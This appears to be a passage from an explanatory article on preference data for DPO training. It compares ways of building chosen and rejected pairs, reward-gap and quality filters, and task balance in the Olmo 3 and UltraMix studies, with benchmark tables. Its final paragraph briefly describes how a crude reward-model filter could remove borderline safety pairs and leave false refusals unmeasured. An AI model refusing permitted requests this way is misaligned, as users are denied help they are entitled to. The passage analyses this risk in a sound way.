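Ettinger and colleagues encountered a more general version of this problem. They tried to improve an older preference dataset by using stronger models to write the responses and a stronger model to judge them. The new data was no better than the old, probably because nearly all the responses were now good and the pairs had little contrast. They then deliberately made the rejected responses worse. The table shows the average over the same nine benchmarks, with a slightly later starting model.

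| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 51.9 |
| Older dataset | 55.5 |
| Stronger models and judge | 55.4 |
| Also guaranteeing responses from weak models | 56.3 |
| Also rejecting the lowest-scoring response | 57.4 |
| Large model's response over small model's, no judge | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pair together | 60.4 |

Before the change, a random set of four responses had about a 33% chance of including at least two from weaker models. Afterwards, every set included exactly two. The method without a judge is even simpler, because it always labels the response from a 32-billion-parameter model as preferred over one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Building the pairs differently raised the average by 5 points, whereas no change of domain in the earlier tests improved on the near-uniform mixture by more than 0.1.

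A second set of experiments supports the idea that the kind of contrast matters. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) compares five public preference datasets, one of them entirely code. In that dataset, the rejected response is usually a copy of the chosen program with deliberate bugs, so the two differ in whether the code works. Training Llama 3.1 8B on it raised the HumanEval score from 57.9 to 70.7. An all-code dataset thus improved the kind of score that extra code lowered for Olmo 3, though the models and training details also differed.

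When two responses differ greatly in quality, they also tend to differ in many other ways. In the Olmo 3 data, the chosen response was often much longer than the rejected one, and in a fifth of the pairs that matched a large model's response with a small model's, it was longer by at least 564 tokens. For chat and multi-turn conversations, Ettinger and colleagues therefore kept only pairs whose lengths differed by 100 tokens or less. The resulting model did worse on some benchmarks after DPO but better after the reinforcement learning that followed.

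Keeping the pairs with the widest gaps in reward is not enough either. When Djuhera and colleagues kept only the pairs above the 60th percentile for reward gap in HelpSteer3, a newer Nvidia dataset, average scores fell by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. When they kept every pair in which a separate reward model agreed with the label, scores rose by 0.7 and 0.4 points. A wide gap helps only if it favours the right response, and a strict cut-off also discards many pairs with small but useful differences.

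### Whether quality matters more than balance

Given these results, one could argue that a developer should ignore balance and just remove bad pairs. The best available test of this idea comes from Djuhera and colleagues, who had Llama 3.3 70B label the task, difficulty and prompt quality of every pair in their five datasets, and used a separate reward model to score the responses. In four of the five datasets, the reward model scored the rejected response above the preferred one in 20% to 30% of pairs.

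Removing those pairs raised the average score by between 0.5 and 1.5 points in all ten comparisons (five datasets and two models), even though it left less data to train on. This strongly supports improving data quality as a remedy.

But high-quality data is not enough if it lacks balance, as the code dataset shows. Most of its prompts were well written, and fewer of its labels conflicted with the reward model's scores than in the other datasets. Training Llama on it improved coding but lowered the score on a test of school science questions from 55.0 to 45.1. The average over 14 benchmarks barely changed, from 50.1 to 50.2.

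Djuhera and colleagues then pooled all five datasets to build a better mixture, UltraMix. They kept pairs with good prompts that were not trivially easy, provided the reward model agreed with the label and gave the chosen response a reasonably high score. After they removed duplicates, 170,000 pairs remained. The filters had cut too many information-seeking and reasoning prompts, so the team added back 17,000 pairs, mainly for mathematics and code, and then 3,000 for information seeking and reasoning. UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets.

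| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| Pool, filtered by agreement with the label | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| Pool, filtered by prompt quality | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| Pool, filtered by prompt quality, with task balancing | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| UltraMix before task balancing (170,000 pairs) | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix (190,000 pairs) | 56.0 | 62.1 |

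Six other open models also did better when trained on UltraMix than on TuluDPO, so the improvement wasn't specific to Llama and Qwen. No single filter was enough for the pooled data. Applying all the quality filters together produced data that did slightly better than TuluDPO. Restoring the balance of tasks then added another 1.9 points for Llama and 1.6 for Qwen, a larger gain than the filters had given.

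The ablation doesn't fully separate the effect of quality from the effect of balance. The balancing step added 20,000 pairs, so part of its benefit could come from having more data. The mix of sources also changed. According to the paper's breakdown, the last step added 3,000 pairs overall, but it reduced the number from UltraFeedback by nearly 9,000 and increased the number from TuluDPO by more than that. Some of this shift may come from duplicate prompts that the removal step assigned to a different dataset, but the extra 3,000 pairs can't account for all of the last improvement.

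Quality filters also change the balance, even when nobody intends it. Coding makes up 12% of TuluDPO but 22% of the 170,000 pairs that remain after filtering, while reasoning falls from 9% to 6%. In effect, the developer resamples the data with weights that depend on which kinds of examples the judge scores highly.

This kind of filtering could harm safety more than the study's benchmarks would show. Djuhera and colleagues left safety labels out of their recipe because they didn't expect them to affect performance, but none of their 14 benchmarks measures harmful answers or false refusals. If a developer filtered the example with 10,000 pairs in the same way, using a reward model that follows the crude rule about alarming words, the filter would delete the 200 borderline pairs and turn a balance problem into a coverage problem. Counting the pairs in each cell before and after filtering would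 reveal the loss, and the developer could then check the rejected pairs by hand.
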